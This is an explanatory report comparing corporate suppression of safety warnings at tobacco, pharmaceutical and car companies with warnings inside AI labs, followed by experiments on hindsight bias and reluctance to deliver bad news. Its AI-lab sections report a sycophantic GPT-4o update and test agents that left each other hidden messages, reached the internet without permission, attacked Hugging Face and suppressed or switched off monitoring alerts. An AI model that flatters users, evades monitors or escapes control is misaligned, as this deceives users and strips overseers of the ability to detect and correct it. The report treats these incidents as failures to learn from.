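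News From The States reports that Brian Schwalb, the attorney general of the District of Columbia, said Meta had called its products safe "when its own internal research confirmed the platforms were addictive and harmful". This remains an allegation because the settlement ended the trial before the court could rule on it. Meta (2026) presented the agreement as building on its long-standing efforts to support teenagers, and called on TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same measures. Thousands of suits by individuals and school districts continue, according to EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026), and one of them may still produce a finding about Mercury.

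### Methods of suppression

DuPont withheld its results, and residents drank the water for years without knowing what was in it. Partial disclosure is harder to detect. In two trials of Vioxx as a treatment for Alzheimer's disease, 34 of 1,069 patients on the drug died, against 12 of 1,078 on placebo. Bruce Psaty and Richard Kronmal, who had access to Merck's documents as experts for plaintiffs, reported in 2008 that Merck had calculated these figures in April 2001. That summer it sent the FDA an analysis that left out deaths after patients had stopped taking the drug, which made the difference look smaller. Merck disputed their account and said that it had kept the regulator informed. An AI lab could do much the same by publishing a model's average score and leaving out the result for the one language in which its safeguards fail.

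A company can also disclose a result and demand more proof before acting. Fred Panzer, who worked in public relations for the tobacco industry, described this approach in a 1972 memo as "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it". SourceWatch's *The RICO Case against Tobacco* reproduces the passage from Kessler's findings. Honest scientists often ask for more proof too, so the demand alone is little evidence of bad faith. A better test is whether the company then pays for the study that would settle the matter. Philip Morris closed the laboratory that was doing such research, and Merck decided against a trial of heart risk.

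Companies that route research through lawyers exploit attorney-client privilege, which lets them keep legal advice secret. The tobacco companies jointly paid for research through accounts that their lawyers controlled, and the lawyers chose projects likely to produce favourable results. Discover's *Seven Days to Go* quotes Kessler calling the lawyers' role "a sad and disquieting chapter" in the history of their profession. She also fined Philip Morris $2.75 million because eleven of its most senior people had broken an order to preserve documents, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v Philip Morris*.

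In October 2025 a District of Columbia judge refused to let Meta keep certain messages secret, because they suggested that its lawyers had advised researchers to block or narrow findings about teenagers to limit the company's liability. Meta replied that these were ordinary legal discussions and that nobody had deleted any research. Companies need legal advice about alarming results. But legal privilege covers the advice, not the underlying facts, so a lab does not make a test result secret by sending it to its lawyers.

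Funding doubt takes more money and usually more than one company. The cigarette makers paid over $600 million to the Tobacco Institute, which told the public for four decades that nobody had proved smoking harmful. They also set up an indoor air research centre, which published influential papers on second-hand smoke without disclosing its connection to the industry. The campaign worked partly because the public could not distinguish scientists with honest doubts from those the industry had picked for their doubts. The records of the other three companies show nothing on this scale.

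Ending the research leaves the least evidence, since nobody can demand results that don't exist. It is also the easiest method to excuse, because most cancellations happen for reasons unrelated to danger, such as a failed pilot or a budget cut. But cancelling a study because its early results suggest harm comes close to wilful blindness. A lab that stops an evaluation halfway would therefore be wise to record its reasons at the time, before anyone knows how the model will behave in public.

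## What is on record about warnings inside AI labs

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, even though some of its own testers disliked it. Four days after starting to withdraw it, OpenAI publicly explained why it had released the update, though no lawsuit had forced it to. The rest of the record on AI labs is rougher and consists mainly of emails that staff showed to reporters, a letter to the Canadian government, and lawsuits at an early stage.

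### The GPT-4o update that felt "slightly off"

Before OpenAI updates a model in ChatGPT, it runs automated tests and safety checks, and experienced staff talk to the new version. It then runs an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. In April 2025 an update to GPT-4o did well on the automated tests, and the users who tried it seemed to like it. But some of the experienced staff who tested it said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

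OpenAI chose to release an update that users had liked, although a few testers had a bad feeling about it. It began the release on Thursday, April 24, and completed it on Friday. Staff monitored usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that the model was flattering people, endorsing their doubts, feeding their anger and encouraging them to act on impulse. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that day that the model's personality had become too "sycophant-y and annoying".

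Late that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the effect. On Monday it started a rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The fault lasted less than a week but could still have reached many people, because ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

The A/B test was unlikely to catch this fault, because people enjoy flattery and tend to prefer a model that flatters them. The same bias had entered the model's training when OpenAI started rewarding answers that got a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes this helped weaken the main training signal, which had been holding the flattery in check. None of its pre-release tests measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and its research on emotional reliance played no part in release decisions. The testers' unease was therefore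 the only sign of the fault, and it looked weak beside two sets of good test results.

OpenAI says none of these testers explicitly flagged sycophancy. But sources told Kashmir Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries of the New York Times, who published their report in November 2025, that the team in charge of the model's behaviour had found the update too eager to validate users and had set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem. If the sources are right, OpenAI overrode staff who had identified the specific problem, which is harder to excuse than overriding a vague suspicion.

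Even if OpenAI's account is accurate, it could have waited a few days, asked the testers what bothered them, and written a test for it. It has since called the release "the wrong call". OpenAI acted quickly once it saw the fault, but rolling back was easy because the earlier version was ready to use and users had had only a few days to get used to the new one.

OpenAI then promised to treat deception, unreliability, made-up answers and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was "proxy measurements or qualitative signals" and the A/B test looked good. Its cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 suggests it meant this. According to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*, the model was due in October and was expected to be much better at working without human help, so OpenAI gave up something valuable by cancelling it. But this time OpenAI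 had test results, and it made the decision two months after its agents attacked another company. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether it would now block a popular update because a few testers felt uneasy.

### The lawsuits over GPT-4o's first release

The best-known claims about GPT-4o concern its first release, in May 2024. Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, after he died by suicide at 16. They allege that OpenAI moved the launch up to the day before Google presented its new AI products. They say that to meet this date, the company cut months of planned safety testing to one week, and that Altman personally overruled staff who asked for more time.

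The claim about the week has some independent support. More than a year before the suit, OpenAI employees told the Washington Post that the company had pressed its safety team to finish testing for catastrophic risks in a week, and had planned the launch party before it knew the results. A spokeswoman said OpenAI had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

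Those tests looked for dangers such as help with biological weapons and cyberattacks. Running them for longer would have revealed little about how months of intimate conversation with a chatbot affect an unhappy teenager. So even if the parents prove that OpenAI rushed, they might still struggle to prove that the rush led to their son's death.

OpenAI's own statements may help the plaintiffs more. In its May 2025 account, the company admitted that research on emotional reliance had not become part of its release process, and that August it acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. A plaintiff can use both statements to argue constructive knowledge, on the ground that a careful company would have tested long conversations much earlier. OpenAI denies responsibility for Adam's death. It says that it did testing before and after release, that ChatGPT directed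 Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he broke the terms of use by getting around the safeguards.

By September 2026, plaintiffs had filed more than 30 suits against AI companies over suicides, shootings and other harms involving chatbot users, and most of the suits were about ChatGPT (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, said that OpenAI and its CEO, Sam Altman, "ignored internal and external safety warnings" (SiliconANGLE, 2026, *Florida AG sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*). He also accused OpenAI of suppressing internal warnings (Fischer, *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*). A company can ignore a warning through bad judgement, but suppressing one implies that somebody wanted to hide it. Suppression is therefore the more serious charge,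 and Florida will need internal documents to show it.

At least eight states had sued OpenAI by mid-November (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). They accuse the company of harming children and of deceiving adults with a product, ChatGPT, that gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to hurt themselves or others. OpenAI answered in October that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would continue to improve the model.

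OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5, but restored it for paying customers within days because many users protested strongly. It retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026. A model that flatters and comforts people will have devoted users, and some of them may be the people it harms, so a lab can't treat protests against a withdrawal as evidence that the model is safe.

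### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems flagged the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a ChatGPT user in Canada who had described scenes of gun violence over several days. About a dozen employees discussed the account, and some urged managers to call the Canadian police. OpenAI closed the account but did not call the police, because it decided that the conversations did not meet its threshold of a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* summarises the Wall Street Journal report of these events.

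The authorities say that on February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home, then five students and a teacher at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. About two dozen other people were injured.

In June, OpenAI had evidence about a user, not about a defect in the model. Rolling ChatGPT back to an earlier version would have done nothing about a person who might be planning a shooting. The useful responses were to close the account and tell somebody who could visit the house. The victims' lawyers also accuse OpenAI of aiding and abetting the shooting. The case belongs with the others because staff escalated a warning, its handling depended on a written threshold, and the threshold turned out to be wrong for this case.

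A lab with hundreds of millions of users needs some threshold for reporting them to the police. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that in one year 5,000 users write something violent enough for staff to consider calling the police, and that five of them will go on to attack someone. If the lab reports all 5,000, the police will investigate 999 harmless people for every dangerous one, and many of those people will have been writing fiction or venting. An account that a dozen employees argue about is presumably rarer and more alarming than these, but the example shows why OpenAI wanted more than a violent conversation before it called the police.

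The rule required a threat to be imminent as well as credible. This was a problem because someone planning an attack over several months won't look like an imminent threat until near the end, and by then may have stopped telling the chatbot about it. Two weeks after the killings, Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company had loosened its criteria to allow for users who never mention the target, means and timing of an attack (O'Leary, 2026). Mental health and behavioural experts now help judge difficult cases. She wrote that under the new rules, OpenAI would report the account it had banned in June.

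O'Leary dated some of these changes to "several months ago", which may put them before the shooting. If so, OpenAI could have applied the new criteria to the accounts it had recently decided not to report. She mentions no such review in her letter. Any company that lowers its threshold for acting should recheck its recent cases, because those that narrowly missed the old threshold are the most likely to meet the new one.

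The ban didn't work either, because Van Rootselaar opened a second account. OpenAI had a system for catching banned users who return, but it discovered the account only after the police had released her name. Closing an account can make a lab lose sight of a person it was worried about. OpenAI has promised to improve the system, but the company's reviewers may struggle to use what it finds. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that has to search through millions of messages and can't keep up.

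### Who overruled the investigators?

Families of seven victims sued OpenAI and Altman in April 2026, and on September 2 people who had been at the school filed 30 more complaints. The new plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's own investigators judged the threat credible and recommended calling the police. They also allege that the global affairs team, which handles public relations and is led by political strategist Chris Lehane, overruled the investigators and that Altman approved the decision.

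The plaintiffs make the claim about Lehane "on information and belief", which means they believe it but don't yet have direct evidence. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Bond that public relations played no role in the decision and that it was "absolutely false" that Lehane took part. Kwon said the investigators and the legal department report to him and work together on the standards for calling the police.

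Kwon's denial doesn't change the fact that some employees wanted to call the police and the company didn't, whoever made the decision. But the motive matters a great deal in court. A manager who applied a written threshold in good faith may have been negligent at worst, while one who kept quiet to protect the company's image could expose it to punitive damages. By apologising to the town, Altman admitted that OpenAI failed to alert the police, but he did not concede why.

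### Warnings before the attack on Hugging Face

The accident at Hugging Face in July 2026 involved models under test rather than publicly released versions. OpenAI (2026) says the main one was an internal research prototype that it never intended to release and has since deactivated and encrypted. The other was GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran in the test with fewer refusals and without the public version's filters. So the attack is evidence about how OpenAI handles warnings, but only indirect evidence about how dangerous the models in public use were.

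Months earlier, two employees had emailed top executives to say that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time, according to *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (The New York Times, 2026). The newspaper's reporters saw the messages, and the two employees said that no extra security measures followed. The headline's "ignored" is slightly unfair, since the executives answered the warning, but their answer is harder to defend than silence because it cited the release date instead of arguing that the monitoring was good enough.

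OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the company takes every safety concern seriously and has internal channels for reporting them (杨, 2026, *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*). The same article reports that president Greg Brockman and chief information security officer Dane Stuckey make most day-to-day security decisions, and that Altman is not deeply involved.

The email was unusually specific in warning about poor monitoring, which is why the attack went unnoticed. Still, hindsight can make any worried email look prophetic, and executives at a large lab must receive many that come to nothing.

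Staff also saw signs of trouble in the tests themselves. In late May an internal team noticed agents leaving each other messages where they weren't supposed to, and in some cases reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 a security monitor raised an alert about more of this activity. On-call staff investigated and decided not to stop the test, according to *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026). They apparently needed a reason to stop it then, but under the 30-minute rule that OpenAI now describes for its most serious alerts, staff in that position would have to pause the test unless they could show that the alert was a false alarm.

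OpenAI was late to learn that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. The worst of the attack took place from July 11 to 13. Hugging Face announced on July 16 that somebody had broken into its systems, and the next day OpenAI asked, as a worried customer, whether the intruder had reached any OpenAI data. OpenAI's own monitors did not raise an alert until July 19. The company found evidence on July 20 that its agents were responsible and said so publicly on July 21, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). It told the public within a day of finding out, much faster than GM or DuPont did, but it had failed to connect its own warnings from May and June with an attack that was already public.

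OpenAI afterwards paused some of its work on models and delayed Astra. In its technical report, published on August 26, it wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Its shorter summary of the report used "should have". The difference may be an accident of editing, but only "should have" comes close to admitting negligence.

The search found many more similar accidents. *Legal risks mount for OpenAI* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that by early October, OpenAI had alerted more than 100 organisations to unauthorised activity by its models. That same weekend, an employee announced his resignation in The Atlantic, writing that "the time for trial and error is over".

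### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. He alleges that it misled the public about its safety practices and created a public nuisance, which in law means interfering with rights that a whole community shares. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable", alleging that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous, removed their safeguards to do so, ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, and broke its own internal policies.

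Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI told state investigators it had lost control of agents during tests more than 80 times, but had publicly disclosed only 27 cases. If California's account is correct, OpenAI itself admitted to the larger number, but so far the only source for this is California, which is suing the company. The gap might have an innocent explanation, since agents can escape control in trivial ways and a company might reasonably publish only the cases that affected someone else. California says it can't tell whether that is so, because OpenAI answered its subpoenas with blog posts, public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

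Bonta also relies on more recent evidence about models in use inside OpenAI. According to Boone, OpenAI itself reported in early October that agents working internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. These models were deployed, though only to OpenAI's staff. A lab that finds this also has to doubt some of its other evidence, because a lack of alerts no longer shows that nothing happened.

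California wants a court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and to make it give up any profits from the alleged violations. It also wants each of the two OpenAI organisations it has sued to pay $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each organisation, the penalties would total $400,000, which is very little for a company of OpenAI's size. California courts have sometimes counted every misleading communication separately, which could make the total far larger. The court-ordered changes would probably matter most.

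Pusateri responded that the suit appears to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major lab has identified. He listed what the company had done since July, including publishing technical and independent reports, strengthening its safeguards and creating a framework for recognising when agents depart from their instructions.

Other labs have had similar accidents. But according to 杨, OpenAI has had the most incidents that it classed internally as concerning, and experts consider some of them the most troubling. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee who now runs a research nonprofit, blamed weak security and careless training at OpenAI, though he thought the other companies were not much better. A high count could also mean that OpenAI has searched harder or reported more. Punishing the lab that reports the most would give the others a reason to look less carefully, so California's complaint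 is strongest where it concerns incidents that OpenAI did not disclose.

### Staff who fear thieves, and staff who fear the models

Some OpenAI employees had been complaining about security since before ChatGPT came out in 2022. They warned that outsiders, including foreign governments, could steal the company's technology fairly easily, according to five people who spoke to Reuters for a story that AsiaOne reprinted as *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). One complaint was that anyone with access to the company's code could read the technical details of many projects unrelated to their own work. In October 2026 federal agents charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, and some former employees said they weren't surprised.

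Theft matters for deployed models because a lab can't restrict, roll back or withdraw a stolen copy. The complaints also went unusually high in the company. The five sources say that OpenAI staff took their concerns to the company's leaders and board, whereas at GM, by most accounts, the warnings about the switch stopped below the top executives. Some OpenAI staff came away thinking that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic. If the sources are right, the warning reached the people with the power to act, so escalation was not the problem here. That would help shareholders in a suit against the directors.

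OpenAI replied that it is among the most targeted organisations in the world and invests heavily in security. It said it keeps much of its most sensitive work, including its model weights, out of the shared code. In August, according to one source, it moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work. That is a serious response, but it came after the Hugging Face attack and years after the warnings.

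The newest warnings concern the models themselves. On November 24, 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be safely released. It also reported that both companies have models that are far more powerful than their public ones and that have been hard to contain in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want training to stop.

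Staff are also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. That would protect the public from misuse, but it wouldn't help with a model that escapes control, since the Hugging Face attack came from inside OpenAI. Anthropic said in its response that keeping a model internal does not make it safe and that the company may slow down or hold back. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could delay its releases. Neither company issued a denial, but the staff are anonymous and Axios did not publish the test results behind their fears, so outsiders can't judge whether a particular model is dangerous or tired and worried staff have alarmed one another.

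### Comparable records at other labs

Meta's clearest record is an internal document of more than 200 pages that told staff what its chatbots were allowed to say. Reuters published parts of it in August 2025. The rules allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved them. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, removed the passages allowing this after Reuters asked about them, and called them erroneous and inconsistent with its policies.

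In one way this is stronger evidence than a failed test, because the company had written down that the behaviour was acceptable. Nobody needs to prove that it overlooked a warning, or argue about whether a test result matters when it shows only what a model might do. However, emails from New Mexico's case against Meta, made public in January 2026, show that child-safety staff objected in 2024 to related plans for romantic chatbot characters that posed as minors. Meta accused the state of cherry-picking documents. The case is mainly about Meta's social media apps.

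In March 2023, two Google employees whose job was to review AI products recommended that the company hold back Bard, its first public chatbot, because they thought its statements were inaccurate and dangerous. Nico Grant and Karen Weise reported in the New York Times that the reviewers' boss, Jen Gennai, removed the recommendation from their document and played down the risks. Gennai said that she had corrected mistaken assumptions and added some risks to the document, and that the reviewers weren't supposed to advise on whether to release Bard because it was an experiment. Google said that it had released Bard only as a limited experiment because of these debates.

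If Gennai is right about the reviewers' job, Google asked them to find dangers but told them not to recommend what to do about those dangers. That is a poor design for a safety review, because executives receive a list of risks without learning which ones the experts would stop a launch over.

There is less public evidence about xAI, the lab Elon Musk founded. Around the start of 2026, people used its chatbot Grok to turn photographs of real women, and some children, into sexual images. In February 2026, The Washington Post reported that safety staff at X, the social network where Grok operates, had repeatedly warned managers that the tools could be used this way. X said it had no tolerance for the sexual exploitation of children, and blocked Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. The warnings themselves are not public, so it isn't clear how specific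 they were.

In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta said their models had also broken into real systems during tests, according to Sabin. In November 2026 four nonprofits (the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI) sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* lists further incidents, including a false report that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police.

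The nonprofits rely heavily on public statements by the companies' leaders to show that the companies knew of the danger. Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at about 25%. Such statements make it hard for a company to claim that it never thought about the risks, but they are weak evidence of what it knew about any particular model. A carmaker's president who says that cars kill people has not admitted that one model's fuel tank is faulty, and courts usually ask what a company knew about the product that did the harm.

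### What is proved, admitted and alleged

No court has yet made findings about what any of these labs knew, so nothing here has been proved the way the tobacco companies' deception was. The strongest evidence is what the labs have admitted.

| | The company admits | Others report or allege | The company answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Testers were uneasy, and releasing the update was a mistake | Staff had identified the flattery before release | No tester explicitly flagged it |
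| GPT-4o's first release, 2024 | The launch was stressful, and safeguards can weaken in long conversations | OpenAI cut testing to a week, and Altman overruled staff | It tested thoroughly and did not cut corners |
| Tumbler Ridge | It banned the account without calling the police, and would call them today | Public-relations staff overruled the investigators | They played no part in the decision |
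| Hugging Face | Staff saw signs in May and June that could have led to an earlier response | Executives put release dates before monitoring, and OpenAI misled the public | Every major lab has this problem, and OpenAI has published its findings |
| Meta's chatbot rules | The document was genuine | Child-safety staff objected to romantic characters | The passages were errors, and the state picked its documents selectively |

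OpenAI has admitted mistakes by the organisation, or by unnamed testers and on-call staff, while the allegations it disputes tend to be about named executives, such as Altman and Lehane. That difference can decide a Californian suit for punitive damages, because misconduct by junior staff alone isn't enough. Two employees emailed top executives to warn about monitoring, and the executives wrote back, so those emails could become some of the most important documents in these cases.

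## Experiments on bad news, hindsight and juries

The email in which two OpenAI employees warned about poor monitoring became news because an attack followed. Without the attack, people outside the company would probably never have heard of it. Court and inquiry records are also biased towards cases that ended badly, and their readers already know the ending. Experiments can avoid both problems because a researcher can give two groups the same facts and change one thing.

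### Warnings that never reach court

Suppose companies receive 1,000 internal warnings in a year. Managers act on 100 of them, of which 40 describe a real danger, and dismiss the other 900, of which 10 do. Those 10 lead to lawsuits. Anyone who studied only the lawsuits would conclude that managers who dismiss warnings are always wrong, but in this example they are wrong about 1% of the time. Dismissing the warnings might still have been a mistake, because ten deadly products could do far more harm than 890 needless investigations. Someone who studied only the lawsuits couldn't judge this, because they wouldn't see the false alarms.

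Court records can show how one failure happened, but they are also a poor guide to which habits make failure more likely. GM had many committees and told engineers to avoid words such as "defect", but companies with excellent safety records may do both. Identifying the habits that matter requires comparing companies that failed with companies that didn't.

### Judging a precaution before and after a flood

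Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was once you know it happened. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, measured its effect on judgments of negligence. They played 76 Stanford undergraduates a half-hour recording, with slides, about a new drawbridge in Duluth. If ice or a loose boat got stuck under the bridge in winter, the river could flood. An operator to raise the bridge would cost the city $100,000 a year, and a flood would do about $1 million of damage, so hiring one was worthwhile only if the chance of a flood was above 10% a year.

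One group heard the evidence as members of a city committee that had to decide whether to hire the operator. The rest heard almost identical evidence as jurors, in a case where the city had decided not to hire the operator and a flood had then damaged a bakery. The judge in the recording told the jurors to consider only what the city knew when it made its decision. Of the 25 committee members, 24% would have hired the operator, but 57% of the 51 jurors held the city liable for not doing so.

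The committee members seem to have been right. The river had reached dangerous levels in five of the previous 60 years (about 8%), and a flood also required something to block the bridge.

Half of the jurors also heard the judge warn them about hindsight and ask them to imagine how events might have turned out differently. The warning made almost no difference. Of the jurors who heard it, 56% held the city liable, compared with 58% of the others. Most earlier attempts to correct the bias had failed too, as Conklin notes in *Mitigating Hindsight Bias* (2022).

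With so few participants, the true gap between committee members and jurors could be anywhere from about 11 to 54 percentage points. The students also decided alone, whereas real jurors deliberate, and some evidence suggests that groups are slightly less prone to hindsight bias. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists three attempts to repeat the original hindsight experiment, which the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published in 1975. One with 890 participants found a clear effect in 2021, but two more recent attempts failed.

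However, the bias has shown up in many legal settings. *Hindsight bias and law*, a systematic review by Harley, Connolly and Bernstein, describes its effects in five areas, including negligence and medical malpractice. *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight*, a summary from Palo Alto University, describes an experiment in which professional judges who knew that harm had occurred considered it more foreseeable and found negligence more often.

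Part of what looks like bias is sensible learning. *Hindsight Evidence*, a law review article, argues that an outcome can be real evidence of how risky a decision was. Suppose the yearly chance of a flood in Duluth is either 1% or 20%, and the two seem equally likely. If a flood comes in the first winter, the chance that the higher figure is correct rises to 95%. The jurors therefore had good reason to think the bridge more dangerous than the committee did, but not to assume that the city should have known this beforehand. Likewise, Boeing's first crash is much weaker evidence of what the company should have believed before it than of what the company should have believed afterwards.

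If an AI lab keeps a model available after an ambiguous test result and someone dies, people will probably judge that decision more harshly than they would have when the lab made it. A dated document giving the lab's estimate of the risk and its reasons would be the best evidence of its earlier thinking, but such documents have cost carmakers a lot of money.

### Do jurors punish a company for weighing costs against lives?

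In 1999 a Los Angeles jury ordered GM to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages over a fuel tank fire that badly burned six people in a Chevrolet Malibu. The jurors had learned of an old GM memo that valued the deaths from such fires at $2.20 for each new car, while the plaintiffs said moving the tank would have cost $8.59. One juror told a reporter, "We're just like numbers, I feel, to them." The judge later cut the award to about $1.1 billion.

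The award helped prompt an experiment by the economist Kip Viscusi, reported in *Corporate risk analysis* (2000). He gave 489 people eligible for jury service a short description of a fatal car accident. The carmaker could have prevented about ten deaths by spending $400 a car, or $40 million in total, on a better electrical system, and had chosen not to. A court had already awarded the victims' families $800,000 in compensation. Each person read one version of the story and decided whether to add punitive damages, and how much.

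Viscusi then ran a smaller experiment on 206 people, varying how the company had used or explained its analysis. The table combines both experiments, using figures from his *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (2015).

| What the company did | Share favouring punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| Made no analysis, and believed the risk was not significant | 85% | $1 million |
| Compared costs and benefits, valuing a life at $800,000 | About the same | $3.5 million |
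| Did the same with the road safety regulator's value, $3 million | No lower | $10 million |
| Made an analysis but never used it (second experiment) | 89% | $3 million |
| Explained that such analyses had led to other safety improvements (second experiment) | 76% | $1 million |

The oddest result is that the company paid most when it followed the government's own method. Viscusi suspects that people treated the $3 million figure as an amount their award should exceed. Another possible explanation is moral outrage, which *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) found people feel when somebody puts a price on a sacred value. But outrage alone doesn't explain why a higher price on life should bring a higher penalty, so Viscusi's explanation fits better.

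Viscusi also blamed hindsight bias. The psychologist Robert MacCoun doubts this in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*. His reason is that everyone in the experiment knew about the accident, and there was no evidence that those who read about an analysis thought the accident had been more likely than the others did.

Viscusi's design can't exclude a simpler explanation. The company that made no analysis believed the risk was small, while the company that made one knew it was leaving about ten people to die. Jurors may have been punishing that knowledge, as they should under the law on punitive damages. *Jurors use mental state information to assess breach in negligence cases* reports experiments that support this reading. Mock jurors rated the defendant more negligent when they learned that the defendant had thought the risk was high, and less negligent when they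 learned that the defendant had thought it was low.

Viscusi's participants may have been right to object. The fix cost $4 million per life saved, so it failed a cost-benefit test that used the regulator's value of $3 million per life. By 2015 the US Department of Transportation valued a life at $9.1 million, which would have made the same fix worth more than twice its cost. GM's memo similarly undervalued a life, at about $200,000. Viscusi calculates that with a proper value, preventing the fires was worth $77 a car.

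*Experimental Simulations and Tort Reform*, by the law professor Neil Vidmar (2004), is much more critical of the wider research programme on punitive damages that includes Viscusi's work. Exxon paid for most of that research while appealing against a punitive award of about $5 billion for the Exxon Valdez oil spill. Vidmar's best objection is that participants often read a page or less, most of it favouring the plaintiff, and heard little or nothing from a defence lawyer. Real punitive awards are also rare. Vidmar and a colleague found an average of about 23 a year in Florida's state courts from 1989 to 1998, only about 7% of them in product cases. The 85% in Viscusi's table is therefore a poor forecast of what a real jury would do, although the differences between his groups may still be informative.

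For a lab, the last two rows are the most useful. An analysis that the company ignored led to bigger awards than no analysis. When the company could explain the analysis as part of a process that had made its cars safer, the median award went back to $1 million. (The fall from 85% to 76% is small enough to be chance.) A lab should therefore record which other safeguards it paid for and why it preferred them, and it shouldn't commission a risk assessment that nobody intends to use. If it puts a dollar value on lives, it should use at least the government's current figure.

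A lab should still keep written records, given GM's trouble with missing notes and the legal risks of ignorance. Viscusi proposes protecting honest analysis by law. If a company followed the government's methods and the safety feature failed the test, the company could show the analysis to a jury, but the plaintiff could not introduce it separately. This might suit carmakers, who have crash statistics, but an AI lab would often have to guess the probability of harm and could choose a guess that gave it the answer it wanted.

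### Keeping quiet about bad news

A written analysis is useful only if it includes the bad news. In 1970 the psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser had students take a phone message asking another participant to call home about either very good or very bad news. When the other person arrived, the students generally mentioned the call, but they were less likely to say what kind of news it was if it was bad. Rosen and Tesser called this the MUM effect, for keeping "Mum about Undesirable Messages".

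The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect* explains that Rosen and Tesser designed the experiment to rule out the usual reasons for silence. The messenger had no quarrel with the recipient, no working relationship to protect and no obvious reward or punishment to expect. An AI lab employee usually has at least one of these reasons as well. An employee can also half-deliver a message, as the students did, by sending the boss a link to test results without mentioning that the model failed.

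Researchers later tested the same idea outside the laboratory by leaving postcards on public transport in five European cities, each with good or bad news for its addressee. When the message was important, strangers returned more of the cards with good news, except in Madrid (*Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown*, 1979). When it was unimportant, they did not return more of the cards with good news. This is discouraging for labs, because people held back bad news when it was important.

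Putting bad news in writing may not make people less reluctant to give it. *It's More Than Self-Presentation* describes an experiment in which 309 people had good or bad news to give face to face, by text or by email. They were more reluctant when the news was bad, and the method made no difference. The reluctance seemed to come from a private fear of upsetting the recipient, whereas earlier researchers had put more emphasis on the messenger's concern about how they would look. If that is right, promising not to punish staff who report problems will remove only part of their reluctance.

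These experiments involve news about somebody else's life, whereas a safety researcher is paid to report on a product, which should make silence less likely. But the researcher may also fear for a job or for shares in the company. In 2016, Timo Vuori and Quy Huy published interviews with 76 Nokia managers, engineers and outside experts about the company's failure in smartphones. Middle managers had been afraid of their superiors and hid how far behind the company's software was. The study has the same two weaknesses as the court records, because it covers a failure and relies on what people said after they knew the result.

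### The smoke-filled room

Sometimes everyone in a room can see the evidence and nobody mentions it. *Bystander Effect*, by Barleben and O'Mahony, recounts that Bibb Latané and John Darley became interested in this after the 1964 murder of Kitty Genovese in New York, when neighbours supposedly heard her cries and did nothing. Newspapers had exaggerated the story. In one of Latané and Darley's 1968 experiments, students filled in a questionnaire in a small room while smoke came through a vent in the wall. The experimenters watched through a one-way mirror as the smoke got thicker, according to a textbook from CNM, a college in New Mexico.

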